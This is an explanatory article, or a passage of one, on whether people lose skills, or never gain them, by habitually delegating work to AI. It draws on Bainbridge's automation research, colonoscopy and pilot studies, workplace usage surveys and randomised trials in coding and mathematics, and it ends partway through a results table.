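# Losing skills by habitually delegating to AI, and how to judge the habit

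## How handing work to AI can cost a skill

Delegating to AI means having an AI system do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise have done, such as drafting a report, writing a program, or working through a set of figures. Someone who repeatedly delegates the same kind of work may lose the ability to do it alone, and a beginner may never gain that ability. Most of the research on AI and lost skill is very recent, but psychologists who studied factories and cockpits described much the same problem in the early 1980s.

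Suppose an analyst at an insurance company writes a claims report every month. One month, short of time, she asks an AI system for a draft, corrects two figures and sends it on. She has already written sixty of these reports, and skipping one draft doesn't affect how well she writes them. But the AI's draft was good, so she asks for one again the next month, and after a year she has not drafted another report herself. Her readers haven't noticed a change, and the reports may even have improved.

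It is harder to see what she has given up. When she wrote a report herself, she had to decide which movement in the claims mattered, try out an explanation, find that the numbers did not support it, and look for another. That work gave her practice for the next report. When she delegates, she still gets a report but loses most of the practice. Reading and correcting the draft gives her some, but only at checking an argument that already exists.

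*Ontological deskilling*, a paper on doctors' expertise, describes the loss of opportunities for "repetition, correction, and consolidation". Economists use the term "learning by doing" for gaining skill as a by-product of ordinary work. Because this learning is a by-product, nobody budgets for it or is likely to notice when it stops. The order of the work also matters. Natali (2025), writing on AI in medicine, points out that trainees build expertise by working on progressively harder cases under supervision, and that a system that keeps supplying the solutions can take the challenging cases away from them.

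### Losing a skill and never gaining it

The analyst is an example of deskilling, because lack of practice is eroding a skill she already had. A new colleague on her team who had never written a claims report without AI would instead risk never-skilling, the failure to gain a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it.

The clearest examples of never-skilling come from hospitals. A doctor seeing a patient with chest pain has to draw up a differential, the list of conditions that might explain the symptoms. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) warns that trainees who always let AI produce the first differential get no practice in producing one, and learn to compare and supervise instead. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) relay the case of a second-year resident, a doctor in specialist training, whose AI-generated note was "flawless" in structure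 and detail. The resident struggled to explain the reasoning behind it, which nobody could have discovered by reading the note. The paper also distinguishes mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a faulty way of working and mistakes it for competence.

How common this is remains unclear. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, found few data and reports that often seem to contradict each other. In one study, endoscopists detected slightly fewer precancerous growths after a period of working with AI, while in another, radiology residents who had read X-rays with AI lowered their error rates. Laurah Turner, who oversees AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that the two studies are not really comparable. Turner suspects that the effect depends on how people use AI, with losses where it replaces effort and some early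 signs of gains where it demands effort. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that the researchers who described the danger to trainees in *Nature Medicine* in May 2026 acknowledged having no direct evidence from medical training. They relied on learning theory and on early signals from elsewhere.

Both dangers arise from cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid, such as a shopping list or calculator, to reduce the mental effort of a task. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, tested on a small scale how it affects performance and memory. They asked 172 students to copy layouts of twelve pictures from one window on a tablet to another. Only one window was visible at a time, so each student could either memorise several pictures at once or keep looking back. Half had to wait two seconds whenever they reopened the original. Those students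 looked back less and did worse at the copying, but they remembered the layouts better in a surprise test.

Offloading still impaired memory in a fresh group of students who were warned about the test. But in a further experiment, students who had to offload as much as possible made up nearly all of the loss if they knew a test was coming. Remembering a layout of pictures is very different from being able to write a report. Still, the result gives some reason to think that someone who intends to learn can offload a good deal and lose less by doing so.

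The copying task also shows why a person's ability should be measured both with AI available (assisted performance) and without it (unaided performance), since one can improve while the other declines. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the resulting risk the "augmentation paradox": AI may improve a doctor's reasoning about the current patient by taking over the work that keeps the doctor able to reason alone.

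Deskilling also has an older meaning, which Harry Braverman made famous in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, an American Marxist, argued that managers break skilled work into simple parts, keep the planning for themselves and give the parts to cheaper workers. On this account, the job loses skill, whoever holds it. A machinist whose factory reorganises this way may keep all his ability but have no use for it at work. Historians dispute how widespread this process was, and those who study the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries find that some trades lost skill while others gained it.

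The analyst is in nearly the reverse position, since her ability has changed while her job description has not. Deskilling here means a person's loss of ability, as in her case, but the two kinds of change are connected. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that people with little training can use AI to do work that once took skill, which drives down wages. Lower wages then give everyone less reason to keep the skill up.

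### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Both meanings apply to a job that consists of watching a machine. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of such jobs in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper deals mainly with the operators of industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

The argument begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much of the plant as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate, and must also watch the system and take over if it fails. Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may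 have become an inexperienced one. He may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy handling of it.

Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve efficiently what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that working knowledge of a process develops only through using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, so people retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Yet operators are called on when something has probably gone wrong and the usual actions will not work. They then need more skill than average, despite having had less practice. The routine work that seemed most worth removing had also trained them for the rest of the job.

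Bainbridge doubted that the operator could even monitor the computer effectively. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The company also asks the operator to confirm that the computer is making good decisions, though it installed the computer because the computer makes those decisions better than he does. He cannot follow each decision at the computer's speed, so he can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the work in the first place, it is hard to know how far to trust his approval.

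The effect grows with time. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", and that later operators would never develop those skills. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible, though simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on human training.

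Bainbridge reasoned from observation and other researchers' studies, not from a new experiment. A plant operator may have seconds to act, whereas the analyst probably has the afternoon if her AI system fails, and Bainbridge remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody is hurrying them. Bainbridge's argument about emergencies therefore applies better to surgery or a crashed payment system than to a monthly report. The argument about checking still applies to the report, because the analyst answers for what it says. If the drafts are nearly always right, she will read them less and less closely, and the rare bad one may well have a flaw that only someone used to building such arguments would catch.

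### What earlier aids show

People have worried about mental aids before, often with little cause. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. Writing did replace much of what people had kept in memory, but few would now give it up. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which simple written reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more, though setting them takes time. But a diary is nearly always available, and remembering appointments teaches people little else.

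Calculators are a closer comparison, because arithmetic is a skill that schools set out to teach. In pooled results from 79 research reports covering kindergarten to twelfth grade, pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching generally improved at pencil-and-paper work. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use appeared to damage basic skills. With thirteen grades covered, one bad result could be chance, or the calculators may have come just as children were consolidating written arithmetic. Because these pupils still had ordinary lessons, the results are weak evidence about what happens when calculators replace lessons.

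The evidence on satellite navigation is more worrying but weaker. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers and found that those with more lifetime experience of GPS had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. But people who get lost easily also have more reason to use GPS. A retest three years later could help show whether the GPS use or the poor memory came first, but it included only 13 of the drivers. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that healthy older people who relied more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower, but were not impaired on objective navigation tests. One explanation proposed in the study is that they had formed their abilities before the devices became common. If so, GPS might do more harm to someone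 who has never learned to navigate than to someone who has.

AI can cover more of a task than any of these aids. A calculator does the long division, but its user still decides what to divide by what. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 editorial in *npj Digital Medicine*, holds that fears about calculators proved unfounded because schools adapted, but reports concern that the comparison is imperfect now that AI is moving into judgement and interpretation. The good outcome with calculators depended on teachers who protected the core skill and moved their pupils on to harder work. It is not obvious what the harder work would be for an analyst whose AI system also chooses the question.

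### How much people use AI at work

According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. A year earlier the figures were 10%, 23% and 45%, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*. Daily use is highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and ranges from 8% to 17% in other industries.

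These figures measure AI use, which is broader than delegation. Someone who looks up a fact with AI every morning has delegated very little. Hours saved are a somewhat better measure of delegation. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed some 20,000 American workers in the summer of 2026 and found that 45% used AI for work at least monthly. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours a week or more, but that group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The sample came from online panels rather than random selection, so the percentages are rough. If they are close to right, only a minority of workers delegate heavily so far, and they tend to be educated and well paid. Workers aged 18 to 24, who have the most still to learn, were less likely to report saving time (25%) than those aged 25 to 44 (39%).

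What people do with the effort they save is less clear. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort. Perhaps they think just as hard about other things, which could build new skills while the old ones fade.

### Three questions for judging the habit

Judging such a habit means asking whether the person is losing skill, whether the loss matters, and who bears it.

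The analyst's reports cannot settle the first of these, because they show only how she performs with AI help. Her own impression may not settle it either. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. They felt more confident and less burdened with the system, even in cases where they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

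Losing a skill can be harmless. Most people who have forgotten how to do long division get by fine. The loss matters more if the person will sometimes have to work without AI or vouch for what it produces, or if their other abilities depend on the lost skill. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Communications of the ACM that society should treat some skills as "non-negotiable", such as verifying a calculation or writing clearly. People may also value a skill apart from its usefulness. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process back to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

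The person who saves time by delegating to AI is not necessarily the one who bears the loss. The analyst may not keep the hours she gains. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI also said that their employer had come to expect more work, against 25% where only a few people used it. Her employer and its customers suffer if she fails to catch a bad draft. Some of the loss may also fall on people who had no say. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that AI makes senior engineers faster but can sabotage younger ones, who benefit from working alongside experts. The analyst learned to write claims reports before the AI system arrived, but her new colleague would have to learn from her now that she has stopped writing them.

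## How to test whether a skill has been lost

A test of whether the analyst has lost skill has to compare the work she does without AI with the work she would have done if she had never started delegating. Nobody can observe the latter, so a good test has to estimate it.

### The procedure

The tester should first divide the skill into parts small enough to score. Writing claims reports, for example, involves spotting which changes in the claims matter, checking explanations against the figures, and writing up the result clearly. The analyst could lose one of these abilities and keep the rest, and a single score for the whole report might hide the loss.

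The next step is to measure unaided performance before the habit begins, using several pieces of work because some months are harder to explain than others. Without this baseline, a poor result later may only mean that the person was never very good at the task. Someone who has already delegated for a year can sometimes build a baseline from old work. The analyst has sixty reports on file, so a colleague could remove the dates from a few, mix them with new reports that the analyst writes unaided, and mark them all without knowing which are which.

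The tester also needs a comparison group of similar people who keep working without AI and take the same tests at the same times. Harder cases, staff shortages or a new reporting format can also change performance, and these affect both groups. The comparison also corrects for the practice that people get from taking the unaided tests. Ideally, the tester chooses at random who delegates, because people who choose to delegate may differ from the start. A person testing only herself has no comparison group, but she can also test a related skill that she hasn't delegated, such as explaining results at a meeting. If both skills have declined, the cause is more likely to be something general, such as a bad quarter, than AI.

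The tester then removes the AI and measures again, with tasks of the same difficulty and the same time allowed. This separates the person's own ability from the quality of the tool. The first attempt or two may go badly just because the routine has changed, so it helps to collect several. A final test, after some weeks of ordinary unaided work, shows whether the loss reverses. If the analyst is back to her old standard within two weeks, she was only out of practice and doesn't need to relearn the job.

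Suppose two groups of analysts both average 70 out of 100 on unaided reports in January. One group delegates to AI until December, when the tester removes it, and the other never delegates. The delegators now score 58 and the others 66. The delegators fell by 12 points and the others by 4, so delegation accounts for about 8 points of the drop. Without the comparison group, the tester might have attributed all 12 to AI. After two months of unaided work, the delegators score 68 and the others 69, so nearly all of the loss has gone.

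Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give a formal version of the 8-point figure, which they call the skilling effect:

skilling effect = average result (AI until now, then removed) − average result (never any AI)

In the example, this is 58 − 66 = −8, and a negative value means deskilling. To estimate it, they propose giving some people AI throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop on staggered dates. Staggering the dates lets researchers tell whether the loss grows with longer use. They wrote with medical decisions in mind, where the software recommends a single answer, but they expect the same ideas to hold for generative AI.

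Few researchers have tested for changes of this kind. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use. In a common design, the same people handle some cases with the AI on and others with it off. Habits they form with the AI on can carry over to the cases where it is off, so those cases no longer show how people who have never had the AI work.

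To test for never-skilling, the risk to the analyst's new colleague, researchers compare beginners who learned with AI against beginners who learned without it, usually in a randomised trial.

### Why to test the parts of a skill separately

Research on airline pilots shows why it matters to name the parts of a skill being tested. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away their automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, mostly in aircraft with a navigation computer.

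The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well, though only two of the 16 reported ever practising with all the flight aids off. When they flew an arrival without the aids, they left the assigned course on one of 48 assignments, compared with none on autopilot. They missed assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often by hand, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Navigating without the computer went much worse. Nearly all the pilots could still work the older radio equipment, but only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot land must climb away, and six then flew the wrong heading. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots remembered the procedures for the equipment but had stopped keeping track of where they were and what came next.

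The pilots had similar trouble diagnosing faults. When the experimenters disabled the warning system and made one altimeter give false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. But only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised for puzzling readings did no better on any of the faults than the others, perhaps because their practice covered only a few familiar failures.

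These results alone do not prove that the pilots had lost anything, because nobody had tested them before they moved to automated aircraft. All 16 did say they had once had considerable training in the older kind of navigation. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe, included a baseline test. The experimenters trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had largely kept their ability to control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures, mental calculation and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

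Most of what people delegate to AI is more like navigating than handling the controls. An analyst who returns to unaided work might still write fluently at her old speed, and she would pass a test of fluency alone even if her reasoning had declined. Every two minutes or so, the experimenters also asked each pilot what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps pilots who follow the computer's work closely keep their skill. But the study had only 16 pilots, and it is just as possible that weaker navigators find it harder to concentrate.

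### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that might become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. They had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

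Late in 2021 the centres acquired an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of the system, so it switched on or off automatically according to the date, and the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues later used the records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the system arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

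The study's main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Before doctors started using AI, the rate was 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies). Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without AI, it was 22.4% (145 of 648).

The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points. That is about 21% of the starting rate, so the doctors found adenomas in roughly a fifth fewer of their patients. Some reports call the drop "6%", which is confusing because a 6% fall would have left the rate at 26.7%. For example, HCAMag's *Skill decay*, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, says clinicians' ability to detect tumours dropped "by 6%". The study was too small to measure the drop precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to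 10.5 percentage points.

The study follows the procedure in having a well-defined skill, a baseline and a second unaided measurement, and its data come from real patients. But it has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the decline.

A good deal changed between the two periods. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger patients have far fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, and the fall remained. But they adjusted for age only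 by dividing patients into under 60 and 60 or over, and they did not know why the doctor had ordered the colonoscopy for more than a third of patients.

The records also lacked withdrawal times, which measure how long the doctor spent inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. If the doctors had begun to hurry on days without AI, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggested a similar explanation, that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when deciding without it. That would still harm patients, but it would need a different remedy from lost skill.

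In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) relay the objection that the secondary outcomes did not decline significantly, and find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, also a drop of about a fifth, and the change narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.071). But advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about one for every sixteen colonoscopies. The doctors may have missed only the less serious growths, or advanced adenomas may have been too rare to show a change.

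The breakdown by doctor is a stronger reason for doubt. Detection fell from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop small enough to be chance, and from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women. The centres with the highest starting rates also fell furthest. This could mean that the best detectors had the most to lose, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern if some doctors and centres happened to have an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal.

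Colonoscopies with the AI switched on had a detection rate of 25.3%, which is better than the 22.4% without it but still below the rate before the AI arrived. Both figures make sense if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had become less vigilant and the AI made up only part of the difference. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, and point out that it would undermine some of the trials that found a benefit from AI, because the doctors in those trials may have been doing worse than usual when they worked without it.

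### What critics and a later trial added

Budzyń and Romańczyk initially said in an interview in The Hospitalist that the size and consistency of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". By December 2025 the journal had printed several letters about the study. In one, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors might be reallocating skill. With AI watching for growths, doctors may spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately.

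In a reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori said their study was designed to generate hypotheses and called for trials with proper control conditions "to determine whether this effect is genuine".

The nearest thing to a replication, which Mori also co-wrote, is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). The study followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which requires no laboratory result. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

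| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group performed significantly differently from when it started. Three of the experienced doctors ended up lower than they started, and three ended up higher.

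Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once doctors stop using AI. That could explain why the Norwegian and Polish results differ, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. The idea is reasonable, but the trial could not test it. The Norwegian doctors used AI for every colonoscopy in the middle phase, so nobody knows whether their unaided detection had fallen by then. The last phase also pooled all of a doctor's later procedures, often more than a hundred, so a dip in the first week or two could disappear in the average.

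The trial has other limits as evidence that no skill was lost. It had no comparison group either, and the less experienced doctors were more than a year further into their careers by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also uncertain enough to be consistent with a loss somewhat smaller than the Polish one.

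Pedersen and colleagues cite a third study with results similar to their own. In it, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. However, the study ran for three years, so doctors may have improved for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. On balance, the colonoscopy research makes a short-term drop in unaided performance plausible, but gives little reason to think that experienced doctors suffer a lasting loss after using AI for a few months.

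### What people report about their own skill

Interviews can reveal changes that routine measures would miss. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year at a North American hospital group that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. They worked with 42 people, including doctors, physicists, hospital administrators and dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans. They ran 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

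The system was a success by the hospital's usual measures, because planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But a senior doctor said "My intuition is rusting", and Ehsan and colleagues used the term "intuition rust" for the gradual dulling of expert judgement. One dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

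The researchers tested unaided work only informally, by asking "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan from scratch. The dosimetrists managed it but took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues report no timings from before the AI arrived and had no comparison group. Partway through the year, they also tried to discourage over-reliance by adding a software feature that showed staff how colleagues had handled similar cases, which makes the later months harder to interpret.

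The study followed people over time, but it mostly recorded their own accounts. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it cites the study as showing a decline "already visible in longitudinal data". The study is more useful for suggesting what to test. Someone judging a team's habit could count how many alternatives people try before they accept the AI's first suggestion, and could do so long before anyone makes a serious mistake.

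Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Each round included four mathematical problems, and accuracy was 95% on the easiest and 48% on the hardest.

Those last figures are for harder problems, not later dates, so they do not show a decline in skill. Respondents could also use ChatGPT on the problems, so the scores do not measure unaided ability. People joined and left between rounds, and there was no comparison group. The survey is more informative about self-assessment, since on the hardest problem respondents' confidence that they were right exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

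Errors of that size are one reason to put little weight on surveys of perceived skill loss. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a 2026 survey in which 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* presents an international survey of how lung specialists perceive the risk. Such worry may come from experience, but someone who has never used AI can also worry after reading about the Polish endoscopists.

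Self-rated ability is hardly better. A person who always works with AI rarely sees her own unaided work, so she has little to base a judgement on. She may credit herself with the quality of the assisted result, and her memory of how good she used to be is unreliable. People misjudge even simpler things, such as how long a task takes. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which software developers took 19% longer with AI while believing it made them 20–24% faster.

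People may overestimate or underestimate how much skill they have lost. A dosimetrist who feels slow without the software may be comparing herself with the software, or remembering herself as faster than she was. Self-reports are a good reason to run a test, and asking people which tasks now feel harder is a sensible way to choose what to test.

### Whether a lost skill comes back

Very little is known about whether lost skills come back. None of the studies above measured a loss caused by AI and then followed the same people through a period of unaided work to see whether the skill returned. The Norwegian trial had the right sequence of phases but no measured loss to recover from. Hümmer and colleagues say that six months was too short to show whether changes reverse. Ehsan and colleagues propose drills in manual planning to rebuild skill, but did not test them.

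Confident statements about whether people can regain lost skills rest on opinion or assumption. Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, told HCAMag that in many cases "the skill is gone" and cannot be redeveloped, but he offered no data. In their mathematical model of skill under AI use, Caosun and Aral assume that workers regain skill at the same rate as they lose it. They chose equal rates for simplicity, so the model isn't evidence that people recover that quickly.

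The length of the habit probably matters. The colonoscopy studies cover months of AI use by doctors with years of practice. Scientific American also describes a 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. The accountants had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade, and when it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The account does not include how long they took to relearn them.

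Because the analyst's new colleague is a beginner, she would have to learn the skill rather than recover it, perhaps years later and in a job where people already assume she has it.

The analyst can learn more about her own case by testing herself than by reading the research. She could write the next few reports unaided and have a colleague mark them against her old ones. If they fall short, she can keep going and count how many reports it takes to reach her former standard. That count is a rough measure of how much work it takes to regain the skill, at least after a break of this length.

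## What trials found in coding, mathematics and writing

Unlike the analyst, her new colleague has no old reports to test himself or herself against. The best evidence about people in that position comes from randomised trials. Some learners practise a task with AI and others practise without it, then everyone takes a test unaided.

Different trials use different tests, so researchers often convert their results to a common scale, Cohen's d. It is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The average person in the higher-scoring group outscores about 58% of the other group when d is 0.2, and about 79% when d is 0.8.

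### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 developers who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as possible. Half had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution to both tasks on request. The other half had only written instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding how Trio works.

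The developers who had used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others (d = 0.74, p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but still large.

The AI group finished only slightly sooner on average, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Some developers spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. But AI did help people finish. All 26 developers who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

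The gap in quiz scores was widest on the questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the median developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Understanding some of these errors requires knowing how Trio schedules work, so fixing them taught developers what the quiz later covered.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

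| How the developer used AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
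| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

This table is a weak basis for advice because the groups are tiny, with only two people behind the 86%, and the developers chose their own way of working. Someone who already understood this style of programming would find it easier to ask good conceptual questions, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone who kept asking AI to fix errors may have been confused from the start, and that confusion would then explain the 24% at least as much as any effect of using AI. Apart from the two people who scored 86%, even the high scorers only matched the developers who had no AI.

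In the recordings, some developers retyped the AI's code by hand. They took longer than those who pasted it, but did not score notably better. Typing out code seems to teach little if the developer hasn't worked out what to write.

Of the 25 AI users whose recordings survived, 21 asked for at least one explanation and four asked only for code, so a group that delegated everything might have learned even less. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with coding agents, which write and run code with little human involvement. On the other hand, these developers earned a flat fee and had no reason to think they would need Trio again. A developer who has to use the library at work has more reason to read what the assistant writes.

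In the first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the developers in the no-AI group used AI despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. A school or employer that runs a similar test but relies on people's word may also have AI users in its no-AI group.

### Mathematics in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, tested AI in ordinary lessons where the results counted toward students' grades. Nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey took part in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems, then sat a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

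The researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT-4 in a chat window much like ChatGPT. The remaining classes had a guided tutor, which was GPT-4 instructed to give hints but never the full answer. For each problem, teachers supplied the tutor with the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

On the practice problems, the students without AI, who had a textbook, scored 28 out of 100 on average. Plain GPT-4 raised scores by 14 points, or 48%, and the guided tutor raised them by 36 points, or 127%. On the exam, the students without AI averaged 32. Those who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored 5.4 points lower, which is the 17% fall that people usually quote. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation (d ≈ 0.2). Despite their much higher practice scores, the guided tutor's students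 did only about as well on the exam as the students without AI.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that most students were copying GPT-4's solutions without working through them. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4 for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. If it had harmed students by teaching them faulty methods, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong through bad reasoning, but the researchers found no evidence of this. Students could copy just as easily from a more accurate model.

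Unlike plain GPT-4, the guided tutor gave hints instead of answers and had access to the correct solutions. The trial therefore doesn't show exactly how much of the protection came from the hints, but the analysis of errors suggests that they mattered more than the tutor's accuracy.

Students who had used plain GPT-4 did not realize they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they had.

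### Fractions, reading and giving up

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of a much shorter exposure in three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In each experiment, one group worked with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided.

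Participants could also skip a problem. A wrong answer cost them nothing, so Liu and colleagues treated a skip as a decision not to try and used skips to measure persistence. These are the results on the three unaided problems:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI earlier | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI earlier | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
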